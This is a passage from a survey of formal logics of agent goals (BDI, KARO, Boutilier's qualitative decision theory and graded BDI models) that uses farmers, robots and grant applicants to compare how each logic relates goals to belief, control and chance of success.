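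Their proof shows only that the eclipse needn't be a goal. If the farmer has no such extra world, strong realism still holds and the eclipse is one of her goals. It is also unclear what the extra world represents, since she is certain that the eclipse will happen. Because the truths of logic hold in every world, Rao and Georgeff accept that their agent has them all as goals, including that it will either rain tomorrow or not.

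Strong realism also changes the chance condition. Under Cohen and Levesque's realism, an outcome can be a goal if it happens in one belief world, but strong realism requires the agent to have a way to reach it in *every* belief world. If we treat the weather as a matter of chance, as in the comparison with decision trees, the farmer has some belief worlds with rain and others without. No branch of a dry world leads to rain, so rain can't be her goal.

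That is the right answer, but the same reasoning can also rule out getting the hay in as a goal. Suppose she thinks the tractor might have broken down overnight, and she has no other way of moving the hay. In one of her belief worlds, no branch leads to dry hay, so getting it in can't be her goal until she has checked the tractor. A designer could avoid some results like this by treating bad luck as a branch within one tree, since Rao and Georgeff allow branches for failed attempts. But a designer could also treat rain as a branch. Rao and Georgeff say that the events leading to a goal may be ones "executed by her or any other agent", so if the weather counts as another agent, rain can be a goal again.

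A weaker constraint, which Meyer and colleagues credit to Sadek, requires at least one world to be both a goal world and a belief world. The agent then can't have as a goal anything it believes is false, but it needn't have as a goal everything it believes is true.

| Constraint | What it requires | An eclipse the agent expects | How possible a goal must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Every goal world is a belief world | Must be a goal | True in at least one belief world |
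| Strong realism | Every belief world has a goal world as a sub-world | May be a goal | Reachable in every belief world |
| Weak realism | At least one world is both | May be a goal | True in at least one belief world |

Under all three constraints, the farmer may have the eclipse as a goal.

Rao and Georgeff's rules for dropping intentions also differ from Cohen and Levesque's. Their *single-minded* agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded or no longer believes that success is an option. Suppose a farmer can move her hay only by tractor and begins to doubt whether the tractor works. She no longer believes that getting the hay in is an option, so she can give up if she is single-minded. Under Cohen and Levesque's rule, she would have to carry on until she believed that the hay would never be in.

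A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, so they can prove that a blindly committed agent will always come to believe that it has succeeded. But they note that this theorem is less useful than it looks, because the proof doesn't depend on whether the agent acts on its intentions. They get a more informative result by also assuming that the agent does only what it intends and that its actions don't overturn its beliefs about what will follow.

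### Unwanted side effects

Realism also turns an action's unwanted effects into goals. In the standard example, a woman wants to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts. All her goal worlds in which the dentist fills her tooth are belief worlds, so she is in pain in all of them, and pain is therefore one of her achievement goals.

Cohen and Levesque claim that their agents needn't intend every side effect they foresee. In the simplified version of their logic, an agent that intends *φ* and believes that *φ* implies *ψ* needn't intend *ψ*, because an intention requires a persistent goal. Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that the filling will hurt. If the dentist mentions a new anaesthetic and she begins to think that it might not hurt, pain can stop being a goal before she is in pain. Pain was then never a persistent goal, so she never intended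 it. Rao and Georgeff object that this explanation doesn't cover a patient who never stops believing that the filling will hurt.

They again solve this by adding a goal world, this time one in which the patient has a filling without pain. She can then have the filling as a goal without having pain as a goal. She still believes that it will hurt, so she can bring a strong painkiller. Rao and Georgeff's goals can still include unwanted consequences, because anything that follows logically from the agent's goals is also a goal.

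The choice of constraint also means compromising on Bratman's consistency requirement, which lets a rational person intend what she doesn't believe she will do, but not what she believes she won't do. *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* concludes that Cohen and Levesque's logic captures some of this asymmetry but doesn't solve all the side-effect problems. Rao and Georgeff's logic solves them, but captures only a weak form of the asymmetry.

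Su and colleagues list the sets of worlds that an agent prefers instead of using a single set of goal worlds. An agent then doesn't have to prefer the side effects of what it prefers. The drawback is that it can prefer having the hay in *and* the pump mended without preferring to have the hay in.

Conditions of chance and control wouldn't solve the side-effect problem. A set of goal worlds doesn't distinguish the outcomes the agent chose those worlds for from the outcomes that merely come with them. The patient can avoid the pain by staying at home, so the pain is possible and within her control, but it isn't her goal because she doesn't want it. An amateur astronomer, by contrast, might want the eclipse very much and still be unable to aim at it.

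### Goals as wishes the agent selects

KARO, a logic named after knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities, starts with what the agent wants. It was the work of van Linder, Meyer and van der Hoek, in *Formalising Motivational Attitudes of Agents Using the KARO Framework*. They use "wish" for every desire, including a desire for something that the agent could easily do. A goal is a wish that is unfulfilled, implementable and selected:

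$$\text{Goal}\,\varphi = W\varphi \wedge \neg\varphi \wedge \Diamond\varphi \wedge C\varphi$$

*Wφ* means that the agent wishes for *φ*, ¬*φ* that *φ* isn't true yet, ◊*φ* that it is implementable, and *Cφ* that the agent has selected it. An outcome is implementable if the agent could bring it about by some finite sequence of actions $a_1, \ldots, a_k$:

$$\Diamond\varphi \iff \text{for some } a_1,\ldots,a_k:\;\; A(a_1;\ldots;a_k) \wedge \langle \text{do}(a_1;\ldots;a_k)\rangle\,\varphi$$

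The first part means that the agent has the *ability* to perform the sequence. The second means that it has the *opportunity* to do so, and that *φ* will be true afterwards. Ability covers the agent's physical, mental and moral powers, while opportunity depends on its circumstances. If the tractor is at the mechanic's, the farmer has the ability to drive it but not the opportunity. Her nephew, who never learned to drive, lacks the ability even when the tractor is in the yard. To have the ability to perform a sequence, an agent must be able to perform the first action now and each later one once it has done those before it.

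Selection adds a condition the general schema doesn't have. The farmer may want the pump mended and be able to mend it, but it isn't her goal until she takes it up. In KARO, selecting is itself an action. An agent has the opportunity to select any of its wishes, but the ability to select only those that are unfulfilled and implementable. Van Linder and colleagues compare this to a built-in aversion to selecting anything else. They test each wish separately, so the farmer can select both the hay and an errand in town even if she has time for only one. They say a designer could easily require that all the goals be achievable together.

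Van Linder and colleagues then check wishes and goals against seven properties that cause trouble in logics of this kind. Wishes have six of them. An agent that wishes to be painted green also wishes to be either painted green or crushed under a steamroller, because the second follows from the first. And an agent that wishes for a peanut butter sandwich and for a Camembert sandwich wishes for both together. They accept this because they regard wishes as passive, with no effect on what the agent does until it selects them. Goals have none of the six, because the selected wishes are just a list, and the agent can list being painted green without also listing being painted green or crushed. Similarly, a patient who knows that a filling will hurt can select the filling without selecting the pain.

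Meyer and colleagues later gave a shorter definition that, for simplicity, leaves out selection. This brings back the steamroller problem. "Painted green or crushed" counts as a goal because the agent wants it, it isn't true yet, and the agent can make it true by painting.

The seventh property is consistency. An agent never has both *φ* and ¬*φ* as goals, because one of them is already true and a goal must be unfulfilled. This is a weak form of consistency, since it still allows two goals that can't both be true at once. While the hay is in the field, the farmer can have as goals both that all of it be in her barn and that all of it be in her neighbour's, because neither is true yet and neither is the negation of the other.

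Van Linder and colleagues also prove that a logically inevitable statement can't be a goal, because it is always true and the wish for it is therefore already fulfilled. The proof doesn't use implementability, and couldn't, because a statement that is always true is also true after anything the agent does. The result doesn't rule out the eclipse as a goal, since the eclipse isn't logically inevitable and hasn't happened yet.

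### Goals and what the agent knows

In KARO, whether a wish is implementable depends on the facts, not on what the agent believes. So if a farmer's tarpaulins have burned and she has no other way to cover her hay, covering it is no longer one of her goals, even if she hasn't heard about the fire.

The definition can also be too broad. Suppose the farmer has money for a lottery ticket and can choose her own numbers, and that the draw will produce the same numbers whatever she picks. Buying a ticket and writing down those numbers is a sequence of actions that would make her win. She has the ability and the opportunity to do this, so winning is implementable, even though she doesn't know which numbers to write.

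Knowledge enters only when the agent commits itself to an action:

$$\text{Can}(\alpha,\varphi) = K\big(A\alpha \wedge \langle \text{do}(\alpha)\rangle\,\varphi\big)$$

$$\text{Intend}(\alpha,\varphi) = \text{Can}(\alpha,\varphi) \wedge K\,\text{Goal}\,\varphi$$

*K* means the agent knows something. The agent can commit to an action *α* only if it knows that it can perform *α*, that *φ* will be true afterwards and that *φ* is one of its goals. The farmer doesn't know which numbers will win, so she can't commit to writing them down.

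But if she has only a 0.9 chance of getting the hay in, she can't commit herself to moving it either, because she doesn't know that she will succeed. Commitment requires certainty, while the standard for a goal doesn't depend on what the agent knows. Most of what people try to do falls between these two standards, which is one reason to use logics with degrees of belief.

### Outcomes that would happen anyway

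Implementability requires only that the outcome follow the agent's actions, not that the actions make any difference to it. Suppose an eclipse is due tomorrow morning and an amateur astronomer can wait until then. Waiting is then a sequence of actions that an eclipse will follow. Since she wishes for the eclipse, it hasn't happened yet, and she can select it, it is her goal. If she knows all this, she can even commit herself to waiting as a way of achieving an eclipse. But she can sensibly aim only at *seeing* the eclipse, which she might miss if she stayed in bed.

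The farmer's case is odder, because whether she can have rain as a goal tonight depends on tomorrow's weather. In the original KARO paper, each sequence of actions has only one possible result. Rain is therefore implementable if it will in fact rain tomorrow when she waits, but not if it will stay dry whatever she does.

KARO thus checks whether *some* course of action ends with the outcome, but not what would happen if the agent did something else. In terms of the general schema, it uses the highest probability of the outcome but not the lowest. Requiring a second sequence of actions after which the outcome is false would not exclude the eclipse, because the astronomer could take a sip of tea now, and there will be no eclipse when she puts down the cup. To exclude it, we have to specify a time, such as ten o'clock tomorrow, and ask whether she can do anything that would prevent an eclipse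 then. Some logics of action make this kind of comparison.

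## How can goals be derived from preferences and controllable facts?

*Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory* (Boutilier, 1994) presents a logic in which agents derive their goals from what they prefer, what they expect and what they can control. BDI logics instead start from a set of goal worlds, and KARO starts from a list of selected wishes. Boutilier's logic also requires that agents be able to make their goals false as well as true. Tomorrow's eclipse therefore can't be an astronomer's goal, because she can do nothing to prevent it.

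Boutilier wanted people to be able to tell a robot what they like and leave it to work out what to aim at. A robot could do this by calculating expected utilities, but it would need a number for every outcome. He notes that collecting these numbers takes at least as many questions as there are possible worlds. His logic requires only rankings of the worlds by how good and how normal they are.

### Two rankings of the same worlds

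Every possible world has a place in two rankings, with ties allowed. The first ranks worlds by how much the agent or its owner prefers them. The second ranks them by how normal they are, meaning how far the agent would expect them. Two kinds of statement describe these rankings:

$$I(B \mid A): \; B \text{ is true in all the most preferred worlds where } A \text{ is true}$$

$$A \Rightarrow B: \; B \text{ is true in all the most normal worlds where } A \text{ is true}$$

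Both kinds allow exceptions. An office worker can prefer coffee in general, but prefer tea if the urn is empty and fresh coffee will take a while, but still prefer to wait for coffee if it is late at night. These preferences are consistent because each concerns the best worlds in a different situation.

A preference about the weather can follow from preferences about other things. Suppose a man would ideally leave his umbrella at home, but would ideally have it with him if it rains. In the best worlds, he has no umbrella. If it rained in one of those worlds, it would also be one of the best rainy worlds, so he would have his umbrella, which is a contradiction. The best worlds are therefore dry, so he prefers dry weather even if he never said so. But he cannot control the weather, and Boutilier thinks calling this preference a goal "is unreasonable".

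### From expectations to ideal goals

Boutilier first approximates a goal as an *ideal goal*, which is anything true in all the most preferred worlds that fit everything the agent expects. Suppose a robot is deciding whether its owner should have an umbrella. It sees clouds, which usually bring rain, so it looks at the best rainy worlds. The owner has the umbrella in all of them, so having it is an ideal goal. If the robot considered only the clouds, it would look at the best cloudy worlds, which are dry, and leave the umbrella behind. If a reliable forecast later rules out rain, leaving the umbrella behind becomes the ideal goal.

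The rain is an ideal goal too, because it rains in every world the robot is considering. An expected eclipse was a goal in Cohen and Levesque's logic for the same reason. In *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*, an earlier version of the theory, Boutilier compares ideal goals to the "wishes" of an agent that can't change its situation. But even "wish" seems too strong a word for the rain, since the robot's owner would rather it stayed dry.

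### Controllable, influenceable and uninfluenceable

To do better, Boutilier divides the basic facts into those the agent can control and those it can't. For each fact it controls, the agent has one action that makes it true and another that makes it false, and neither action has any other effect. Propositions then fall into three types:

- A proposition is *controllable* if the agent can make it true and can make it false, whatever the uncontrollable facts are. For the farmer, "the hay is covered" is controllable.
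- It is *influenceable* if the agent can do this in at least some circumstances. "The hay stays dry" is influenceable but not controllable. If it rains, the hay stays dry only if she covers it, but if it doesn't rain, the hay stays dry whatever she does.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if there are no circumstances in which the agent can do this. "It rains tomorrow" is uninfluenceable.

A *complete-knowledge goal* is a controllable proposition that is true in all the most preferred worlds that fit what the agent expects and cannot influence. If *U* stands for the uninfluenceable facts that the agent expects, the definition is:

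$$\text{Goal}\,\varphi \iff \varphi \text{ is controllable and } I(\varphi \mid U)$$

The name reflects an assumption that the agent has an expectation about every uncontrollable fact.

The eclipse isn't a goal under this definition, because nobody can prevent it. The definition also gives the right result for McDermott's rescuer, who is sure that he will save Little Nell. He controls whether she is safe, so he sets aside his belief that she will be safe before he looks for the best worlds. She is safe in those worlds, so her safety is still his goal.

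Requiring full control has an odd consequence, however. If the farmer expects rain, covering the hay is her goal, but keeping it dry is not, because keeping it dry is only influenceable. Yet she covers the hay only to keep it dry. Control is also all or nothing in this logic, which leaves out actions that only make an outcome more likely.

### Tea, coffee and the thermostat

In Boutilier's main example, a robot prepares an office before its owner arrives. It can bring coffee, bring tea and turn the thermostat up or down. The owner prefers tea and a high setting if it's raining, and coffee and a low setting otherwise. The right drink matters more to him than the right temperature, and he doesn't mind finding both drinks. The sky is overcast, so the robot expects rain. The office has no drinks yet, and the thermostat is set low.

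On a rainy day, the owner ranks the possibilities as follows, and coffee makes no difference:

| Tea | Thermostat | Rank on a rainy day |
|---|---|---|
| yes | high | 1 |
| yes | low | 2 |
| no | high | 3 |
| no | low | 4 |

The robot can't derive its goals just by taking its ideal goals and deleting the ones it can't control, which are the overcast sky and the rain. Its ideal goals depend on everything it currently believes, including that there are no drinks and that the thermostat is low. The only worlds that fit all these beliefs have rank 4. After the deletion, its remaining goals would be to bring nothing and leave the thermostat low, which is the worst it could do on a rainy day.

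The mistake is to let facts that the robot can change limit the worlds it considers. To find its complete-knowledge goals, the robot holds fixed only the overcast sky and the rain, which it cannot change, and looks for the best worlds consistent with them. All of those worlds have tea and a high thermostat setting, so these are its goals. The robot can achieve them by bringing tea and turning up the thermostat, or by doing both and also bringing coffee. Boutilier is usually interested in the smaller set of actions, since it takes less work.

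The robot may still need to use facts it can change as evidence, since a thermostat left high can be a sign of rain. Once it has predicted the weather, it can ignore the current setting when choosing the best one.

Like wishes in KARO, these goals include whatever follows logically from them, as long as it is controllable. The robot therefore also has the goal that there be tea *or* coffee, which it could achieve by bringing only coffee. But Boutilier treats goals as conditions that the best outcome has to meet, so meeting one of them may not be enough. The robot should choose a set of actions that guarantees all its goals at once, and bringing only coffee doesn't guarantee tea.

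### Taking an umbrella without a forecast

Suppose the robot has no idea whether it will rain. In Boutilier's umbrella example, the owner would rather have an umbrella in the rain than carry one on a dry day for nothing:

| Action | If it stays dry | If it rains |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | best | worst |
| Take the umbrella | third best | second best |

Under the definition of a complete-knowledge goal, the robot should now leave the umbrella, because the best worlds are dry ones without it. Boutilier proves that when knowledge is incomplete, this definition always gives the same goals as an *optimistic* rule (maximax in decision theory), under which the agent chooses an action whose best possible outcome is at least as good as that of any other action. Under a *cautious* rule (maximin), the agent compares the worst possible outcomes instead. The robot should then take the umbrella,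 because the worst possible outcome with it is third best, while the worst without it is the worst of all.

Two robots with the same preferences, beliefs and abilities can therefore have opposite goals. Boutilier thinks optimism may be sensible if someone helpful will settle the unknown facts, and caution if an opponent will. The weather is neither helpful nor hostile, so he suggests that a cautious agent choosing between actions whose worst outcomes are equally good should also consider their other possible outcomes.

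The robot could also ring the weather office before deciding. A cautious robot will change its mind only if it hears that the day will be dry, and an optimistic one only if it hears that it will rain. Sometimes two pieces of information are useful only together. Suppose rain or deer could ruin the farmer's hay overnight, and covering the hay protects it from both. If she is cautious, she will leave it uncovered if she hears both that the night will be dry and that the deer have gone, but not if she hears only one of these.

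### The cost of treating likely facts as certain

When an agent does have expectations, Boutilier's method treats them as certain. The agent first decides what to expect and only then considers what it prefers. It can therefore do worse than an agent that maximises expected utility, and Boutilier calculates how much worse. Suppose that the probability that the agent's expectations fail is at most *ε*, and that Δ is the difference in utility between the best and worst worlds. Then:

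$$\text{expected loss} \leq \varepsilon\Delta$$

If the expectations hold, no actions have a better result than the ones that achieve the agent's goals. Those actions can turn out worse than others only if an expectation fails. The probability of that is at most *ε*, and the difference in results is then at most Δ.

Boutilier also gives a condition under which actions that achieve the agent's goals are at least as good, on average, as any others. If *δ* is the smallest gap in utility between neighbouring ranks, the condition is:

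$$\delta(1-\varepsilon) \geq \varepsilon\Delta$$

The left side is the least these actions gain, on average, from cases where the expectations hold, and the right side is the most they can lose from the other cases.

In the thermostat example, let the four ranks be worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, and let the chance of rain be 0.8. Then *ε* is 0.2 and Δ is 3, so the expected loss is at most 0.6. If the robot brings only tea and turns up the thermostat, the owner gets 3 if it rains. If it doesn't rain, he has no coffee and the office is too warm, so he gets 0. The expected utility is 0.8 × 3, or 2.4. If the robot also brings coffee, he gets 2 on a dry day, and the expected utility rises to 2.8. No other actions do better, so choosing the smaller set lowers the expected utility by 0.4. Coffee is worth bringing in case the robot is wrong about the rain, as long as it isn't much trouble, but a robot that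 treats rain as certain has no reason to bring it.

When *δ* is 1, the second condition holds as long as the chance of rain is at least 0.75. If the chance is only 0.7, tea and a high thermostat have an expected utility of 2.1. The robot would do better to bring both drinks and leave the thermostat low, which has an expected utility of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3, or 2.3.

The method is much less reliable when a failed expectation would be disastrous. Boutilier imagines someone who could run across a freeway or use a crosswalk, which would take five minutes longer. People who run across normally reach the other side, so he expects to be safe. Since he prefers to arrive early, his goal is to run. Suppose saving five minutes is worth 1 to him, being hit is worth −100,000, and the chance of being hit is one in a thousand. The expected utility of running is then about −99, while using the crosswalk is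 worth 0 if it's safe. His expectation is far more reliable than the robot's forecast of rain, but being hit would be so bad that the error bound is about 100.

Boutilier accepts that an agent has to weigh the likelihood of a mistake against its consequences. It can't do this with two separate rankings, because they don't show whether a given difference in preference outweighs a given difference in normality. He suggests that people's instructions could supply some of this information. If an owner tells a robot to run across the street to save three minutes on fetching coffee, the robot can infer that running is also worth the risk when a courier's deadline is at stake.

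In *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, Pearl (1993) puts likelihood and preference on comparable scales, rating events by how surprising they would be and outcomes by how good or bad they are. The ratings are whole numbers that stand for orders of magnitude, and each degree of surprise cancels one degree of badness. Suppose being hit while running across a freeway is bad to degree 2 but surprising only to degree 1. Running across is then still bad to degree 1, and a gain of five minutes is too small to offset this. Tan and Pearl (1994), in *Qualitative Decision Theory*, likewise allow surprising worlds to count if they are extremely good or bad. Boutilier objects that Pearl's approach requires more information, because someone has to supply the comparable scales.

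But a method with comparable scales still needs a control condition. Under Pearl's method, a person should take an umbrella on a cloudy day, which is correct because getting wet is a serious possibility. But a person without an umbrella should stop the rain. Pearl calls this "certainly useless advice" and explains that his rankings contain no information about what a person can control. He suggests adding this information to the description of causes and effects, by giving actions burdensome preconditions and specifying that an action has no effect until its preconditions are met.

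### Knowing what one can control

Boutilier also points out a circularity in deriving goals from abilities. An agent needs to know what it can control before it can derive its goals, but it may have to make a plan to find out what it can control, and it usually starts planning only once it has a goal. For example, the farmer may not know whether she can get the hay in by dark until she has worked out how many trips the trailer would need, which is already planning for something that isn't yet her goal.

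She can't avoid this by planning for every possible outcome in advance, because there are too many. Boutilier therefore lets an agent begin with a rough idea of its abilities. The farmer treats covering the hay and going to town as controllable because she has usually managed each. She may then derive the goal of doing both and find, when she works out the details, that there isn't time. She then has to rule out that combination and derive her goals again. This avoids the circle, but she will keep having to start again if her rough idea is often wrong.

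The rough idea also assumes that an agent can undo whatever it can do. Cholvy and Garion (2003), in *Distribution of Goals Addressed to a Group of Agents*, object that someone who can sand a door can't unsand it. Suppose an agent should lacquer a door if it has been sanded and leave it unlacquered otherwise, and the door is already sanded. Under Boutilier's definition, the agent controls whether the door is sanded, so the fact that it is sanded is set aside. The agent then has only conditional goals, to lacquer the door if it is sanded and not to lacquer it otherwise. Cholvy and Garion let the agent sand the door but not unsand it, so it is a fixed fact that the door is sanded, and the agent's goal is to lacquer it.

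They also require only that the agent be able to make a goal true, or keep it true, in its current situation. A farmer who expects rain can have dry hay as a goal. However, their agent also has the goal of keeping the door sanded, although nobody could make it unsanded. Like KARO, their definition allows some goals that don't depend on what the agent does.

### Goals for a group

Cholvy and Garion mainly wanted to divide a group's goals among its members. They imagine a central authority that knows what each member can do and has committed to doing. The members share the same beliefs, and the group controls anything that any member controls. A member can commit to making something true, commit to not making it true, or make no commitment.

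Suppose two workers have a bare, unsanded door. If they sand it, it should have lacquer and no wallpaper, and if they don't, it should have wallpaper and no lacquer. The first worker can apply or remove lacquer. The second can sand the door and put up or take down wallpaper. As a group, their goal is to get exactly one of the two finishes onto the door. But until the second worker says whether she will sand it, neither has an individual goal, because the right finish depends on her decision.

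If she commits to not sanding the door, both workers can treat it as permanently unsanded. Her goal is then to put up wallpaper, and his is to leave the door unlacquered. If she commits to sanding it, his goal is to lacquer it. He doesn't control her decision, although the group does, so once she commits, he can take it as given, much as the farmer takes the weather.

The method requires the members' commitments to be compatible with the group's goals. If the second worker commits to sanding the door and the first commits to not lacquering it, at least one of them has to reconsider, but Cholvy and Garion don't say which. They prove that when the commitments are compatible, any single fact that is a goal of the group is also a goal of at least one member. Several members may share that goal, so two workers who can both sand a door may both set out to do it.

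## How high must the chance of success be?

Boutilier's agents treat whatever they expect as certain, but people often pursue goals with much less certainty. A scientist who applies for a grant may have only a 0.1 chance of winning it. A logic with degrees of belief can represent such a chance, but its designer has to decide how high the chance must be before a desire can become a goal. The designer could accept any chance above zero or set a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. Or the designer could set no minimum and have the agent weigh its chance of success against the value of succeeding and what it would give up by trying.

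### Any chance above zero

Under Cohen and Levesque's realism, an outcome with any chance at all can be a goal, since a goal has to come true in only one of the worlds that fit the agent's beliefs. But careful people rule out very little. Barrett points out in *In Defence of Moderation* that even someone who is highly confident that infinite value is impossible, or that she can't bring it about, can't be completely sure. The same is true of ordinary outcomes. A farmer who thinks church bells don't affect the weather might still allow one chance in a trillion that they do. So a rule that excludes only outcomes with no chance would exclude hardly anything she wants.

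Logicians avoid this by leaving far-fetched worlds out of their models, but deciding which worlds are too far-fetched amounts to applying an unstated threshold.

### Choosing goals by degree of possibility

A more explicit method comes from da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, in *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation*. They use possibility theory, which gives each world *w* a degree of possibility π(*w*) between 0 and 1. A degree of 1 means that nothing the agent believes counts against that world, and a degree of 0 means that the agent rules it out. At least one world must have degree 1. The possibility Π of an outcome is that of the most possible world where it happens, and the agent believes the outcome to the extent that its opposite is *not* possible:

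$$\Pi(A) = \max_{w \in A} \pi(w) \qquad\qquad \text{Bel}(A) = 1 - \Pi(\neg A)$$

These degrees follow different rules from probabilities. The probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. With degrees of possibility, at least one of the two must be 1. If the farmer has no idea whether it will rain, both are 1, and her degree of belief in each is 0. A possibility of 1 therefore means only that the outcome wouldn't surprise her. Two independent outcomes that each have a probability of 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.64, but two outcomes that each have a possibility of 0.8 can have a joint possibility of 0.8.

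An agent in this model selects a set of desires as its goals. Let J(*S*) be how desirable it would be to fulfil every desire in the set *S*, judged by the least desirable world in which that happens. For a given level of possibility *γ*, the agent takes the most desirable of the sets that are at least that possible:

$$G_\gamma = \arg\max_{S} J(S) \quad \text{among sets with } \Pi(S) \geq \gamma$$

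The test applies to the whole set, so the farmer can't select both the hay and an errand in town if she is sure she has time for only one.

The agent then uses the highest *γ* at which any set qualifies. Suppose a neighbour whom the farmer trusts to degree 0.4 tells her that the tractor is broken. This lowers the possibility of getting the hay in to 0.6. She wants the hay in to degree 0.9, and she wants to mend a gate to degree 0.2, which is fully possible. Mending the gate qualifies at the highest *γ*, so it becomes her only goal, however much more she wants the hay in. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi accept that their agents, which they describe as "pragmatic and risk-averse", may pass over more desirable sets. But few people would call it pragmatic to put the gate ahead of the hay because of a report trusted only to degree 0.4. If a designer fixed *γ* at 0.5 instead, getting the hay in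 would be her goal.

Their own example doesn't show this effect. An academic's paper has been accepted at a conference, and he fully wants to pay the registration fee. His co-author, who was going to present the paper, now says he can't. The academic trusts his co-author only to degree 0.75, so he wants to present the paper himself only to that degree. The model selects only paying the fee. Presenting the paper is also fully possible, but the model leaves it out because paying the fee already reaches the highest degree of desire, and adding the talk can't raise it.

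### Probabilities and payoffs

In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff added ordinary probabilities to their logic, and payoffs for the paths an agent might take. Their example is a politician, Phil, who is sure to keep his seat in the House of Representatives but could stand for the Senate. Keeping the House seat is worth 200 to him, winning a Senate seat 300, and losing the Senate race 100. He can also commission an opinion poll first, and the probability that most people will favour the switch is 0.42.

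If Phil is cautious and compares only the worst outcomes, he intends to stand for the House, however good his chances in the Senate race. If he maximises expected value, he intends to commission the poll, then stand for the Senate if most people favour it and for the House if they don't. The payoffs determine how high his chance of winning the Senate race must be, so nobody has to set a threshold in advance. With these payoffs, the Senate is the better choice whenever that chance is above one half. If losing were worth 0 instead of 100, the chance would have to be above two thirds.

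This threshold applies only to Phil's intentions. Strong realism still requires that he be able to reach a goal in every world he thinks possible. He can therefore have the goal of standing for the Senate but not of winning, even if his probability of winning is 0.99, because he would lose in at least one of those worlds.

### Degrees of belief, desire and intention

In a graded BDI model, beliefs, desires and intentions all have degrees. Casali, Godo and Sierra (2005), in *Graded BDI Models for Agent Architectures*, calculate how strongly an agent should intend an outcome from three numbers between 0 and 1. These are the degree *d* to which the agent desires the outcome, the cost *c* of a plan for achieving it, and the probability *r* that the plan will achieve it:

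$$\text{intention} = r \times \frac{d + (1 - c)}{2}$$

They apply the formula to a travel agent program whose client lives in Rosario, in Argentina. The client wants a holiday that is restful and also takes her to new places, to degree 0.9, and strongly objects to travelling more than 1,000 kilometres. That rules out two destinations and leaves four:

| Destination | Chance of both rest and new places | Cost | Strength of intention |
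|---|---|---|---|
| La Cumbrecita | 1 | 0.67 | 0.615 |
| Villa Gesell | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.317 |
| Carlos Paz | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.178 |
| Mar del Plata | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.105 |

The 0.48 for Villa Gesell is a 0.8 chance of rest multiplied by a 0.6 chance of new places, assuming the two are independent. The program chooses La Cumbrecita, although it costs the most. It doesn't rule out any destination merely because the chance is low. The agent can refuse to act on an intention that is too weak, but an intention may be weak because of a low chance, a mild desire or a high cost.

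Simply averaging desire and cheapness has odd results, though. A free outing that the client barely wants, to degree 0.1, would score 0.55 if it were sure to succeed, which puts it well ahead of Villa Gesell. The later version, *A graded BDI agent model to represent and reason about preferences* (2011), instead subtracts the cost from *u*(*d*), the amount that the agent would pay for an outcome it desires to degree *d*. It then rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1:

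$$\text{intention} = h\big(r \times (u(d) - c)\big)$$

This rule requires a minimum degree of desire before the agent looks for a plan, and a minimum degree of belief that the plan's preconditions hold, but it still sets no minimum for *r*, the chance of success. It also multiplies the cost by *r*, as if the client got her money back whenever she failed to relax. Expected utility would subtract the whole cost, giving *r* × *u*(*d*) − *c*. The difference matters most when success is very unlikely. For the farmer's lottery ticket, which costs 2 and has one chance in ten million of winning 1,000,000, expected utility gives about −1.9, while the quantity inside *h* is about +0.1.

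Belkaid and Sabouret (2014), in *A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents*, set a minimum degree for desire but not for belief in success. Their virtual recruiter, built for job interview practice, has an outcome as a goal if it desires the outcome to a degree above 0.7, believes to some degree that the outcome will come about, and doesn't strongly believe that the outcome would spoil something the recruiter cares about more. They describe goals as desires that the agent believes achievable, but their definition, read literally, allows a degree of belief of 0, which they explain as finding something not plausible at all.

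The recruiter requires a minimum chance of success only when it chooses how to reach a goal. It intends an action as a means to a goal only if it believes to a degree above 0.75 that the action will achieve that goal. Belkaid and Sabouret tested the system with 30 volunteers, but they were comparing friendly, neutral and challenging recruiters, so the results don't show whether either threshold is a good one.

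### Three jobs and ten grants

Bratman's objection to a minimum probability for intentions also applies to fixed thresholds for goals. Suppose the farmer has three independent jobs to do today, each with a 0.8 chance of success, and the threshold is 0.6. Each job meets the threshold, but her chance of finishing all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, which is below it.

The problem is less serious for goals, because a person can aim at each of two targets without aiming to hit both. A designer could therefore count each job as a goal without counting finishing all three as one, but this is odd if the farmer has planned her day around finishing all three. The designer could instead apply the threshold to the whole set, but would then have to drop a job even though nothing is wrong with any of them. A long enough list falls below the threshold however reliable each goal is. For example, fifty-one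 independent goals with a chance of 0.99 each have a joint probability just below 0.6.

Degrees of possibility avoid this result, since three goals that are each possible to degree 0.8 can all be possible together to the same degree. The same is true of forty goals. If 0.8 were instead the probability of achieving each goal, and the goals were independent, the chance of achieving all forty would be about one in 7,500. An agent that used only degrees of possibility could not tell from them that it had too many goals.

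The opposite happens when a person has many ways to reach one end. A scientist plans ten independent grant applications, each with a 0.1 chance of success. At a threshold of 0.5, winning any particular grant fails. But her chance of winning at least one is:

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

So funding her research can be a goal, but winning any particular grant can't. One might reply that she only needs the goal of submitting each application, which she can be nearly certain of doing. But she also studies what each funder likes and tailors her proposal to match, which is hard to explain unless she is trying to win that grant.

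The threshold gives stranger results if she writes the applications one at a time. After four rejections, she has six left, and her chance of winning at least one grant has fallen to 0.47, so by the threshold, funding her research is no longer her goal. Yet if she needs only one grant, her reason to write the next application is, if anything, stronger than before, because fewer later applications could make up for a rejection.

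*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game in which every possible result is improbable. For example, a computer might pick a whole number from −1 to 998 at random and pay the player that many dollars. The game is clearly worth playing, since she can lose at most a dollar and will probably win hundreds. But each result has a probability of only one in a thousand, so someone who ignored every result that improbable would have nothing left to consider. Similarly, the farmer's 0.9 chance of getting the hay in is made up of many tiny chances of getting it in at particular moments, so whether an outcome passes a threshold depends on how finely one describes it.

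### A small chance of a large benefit

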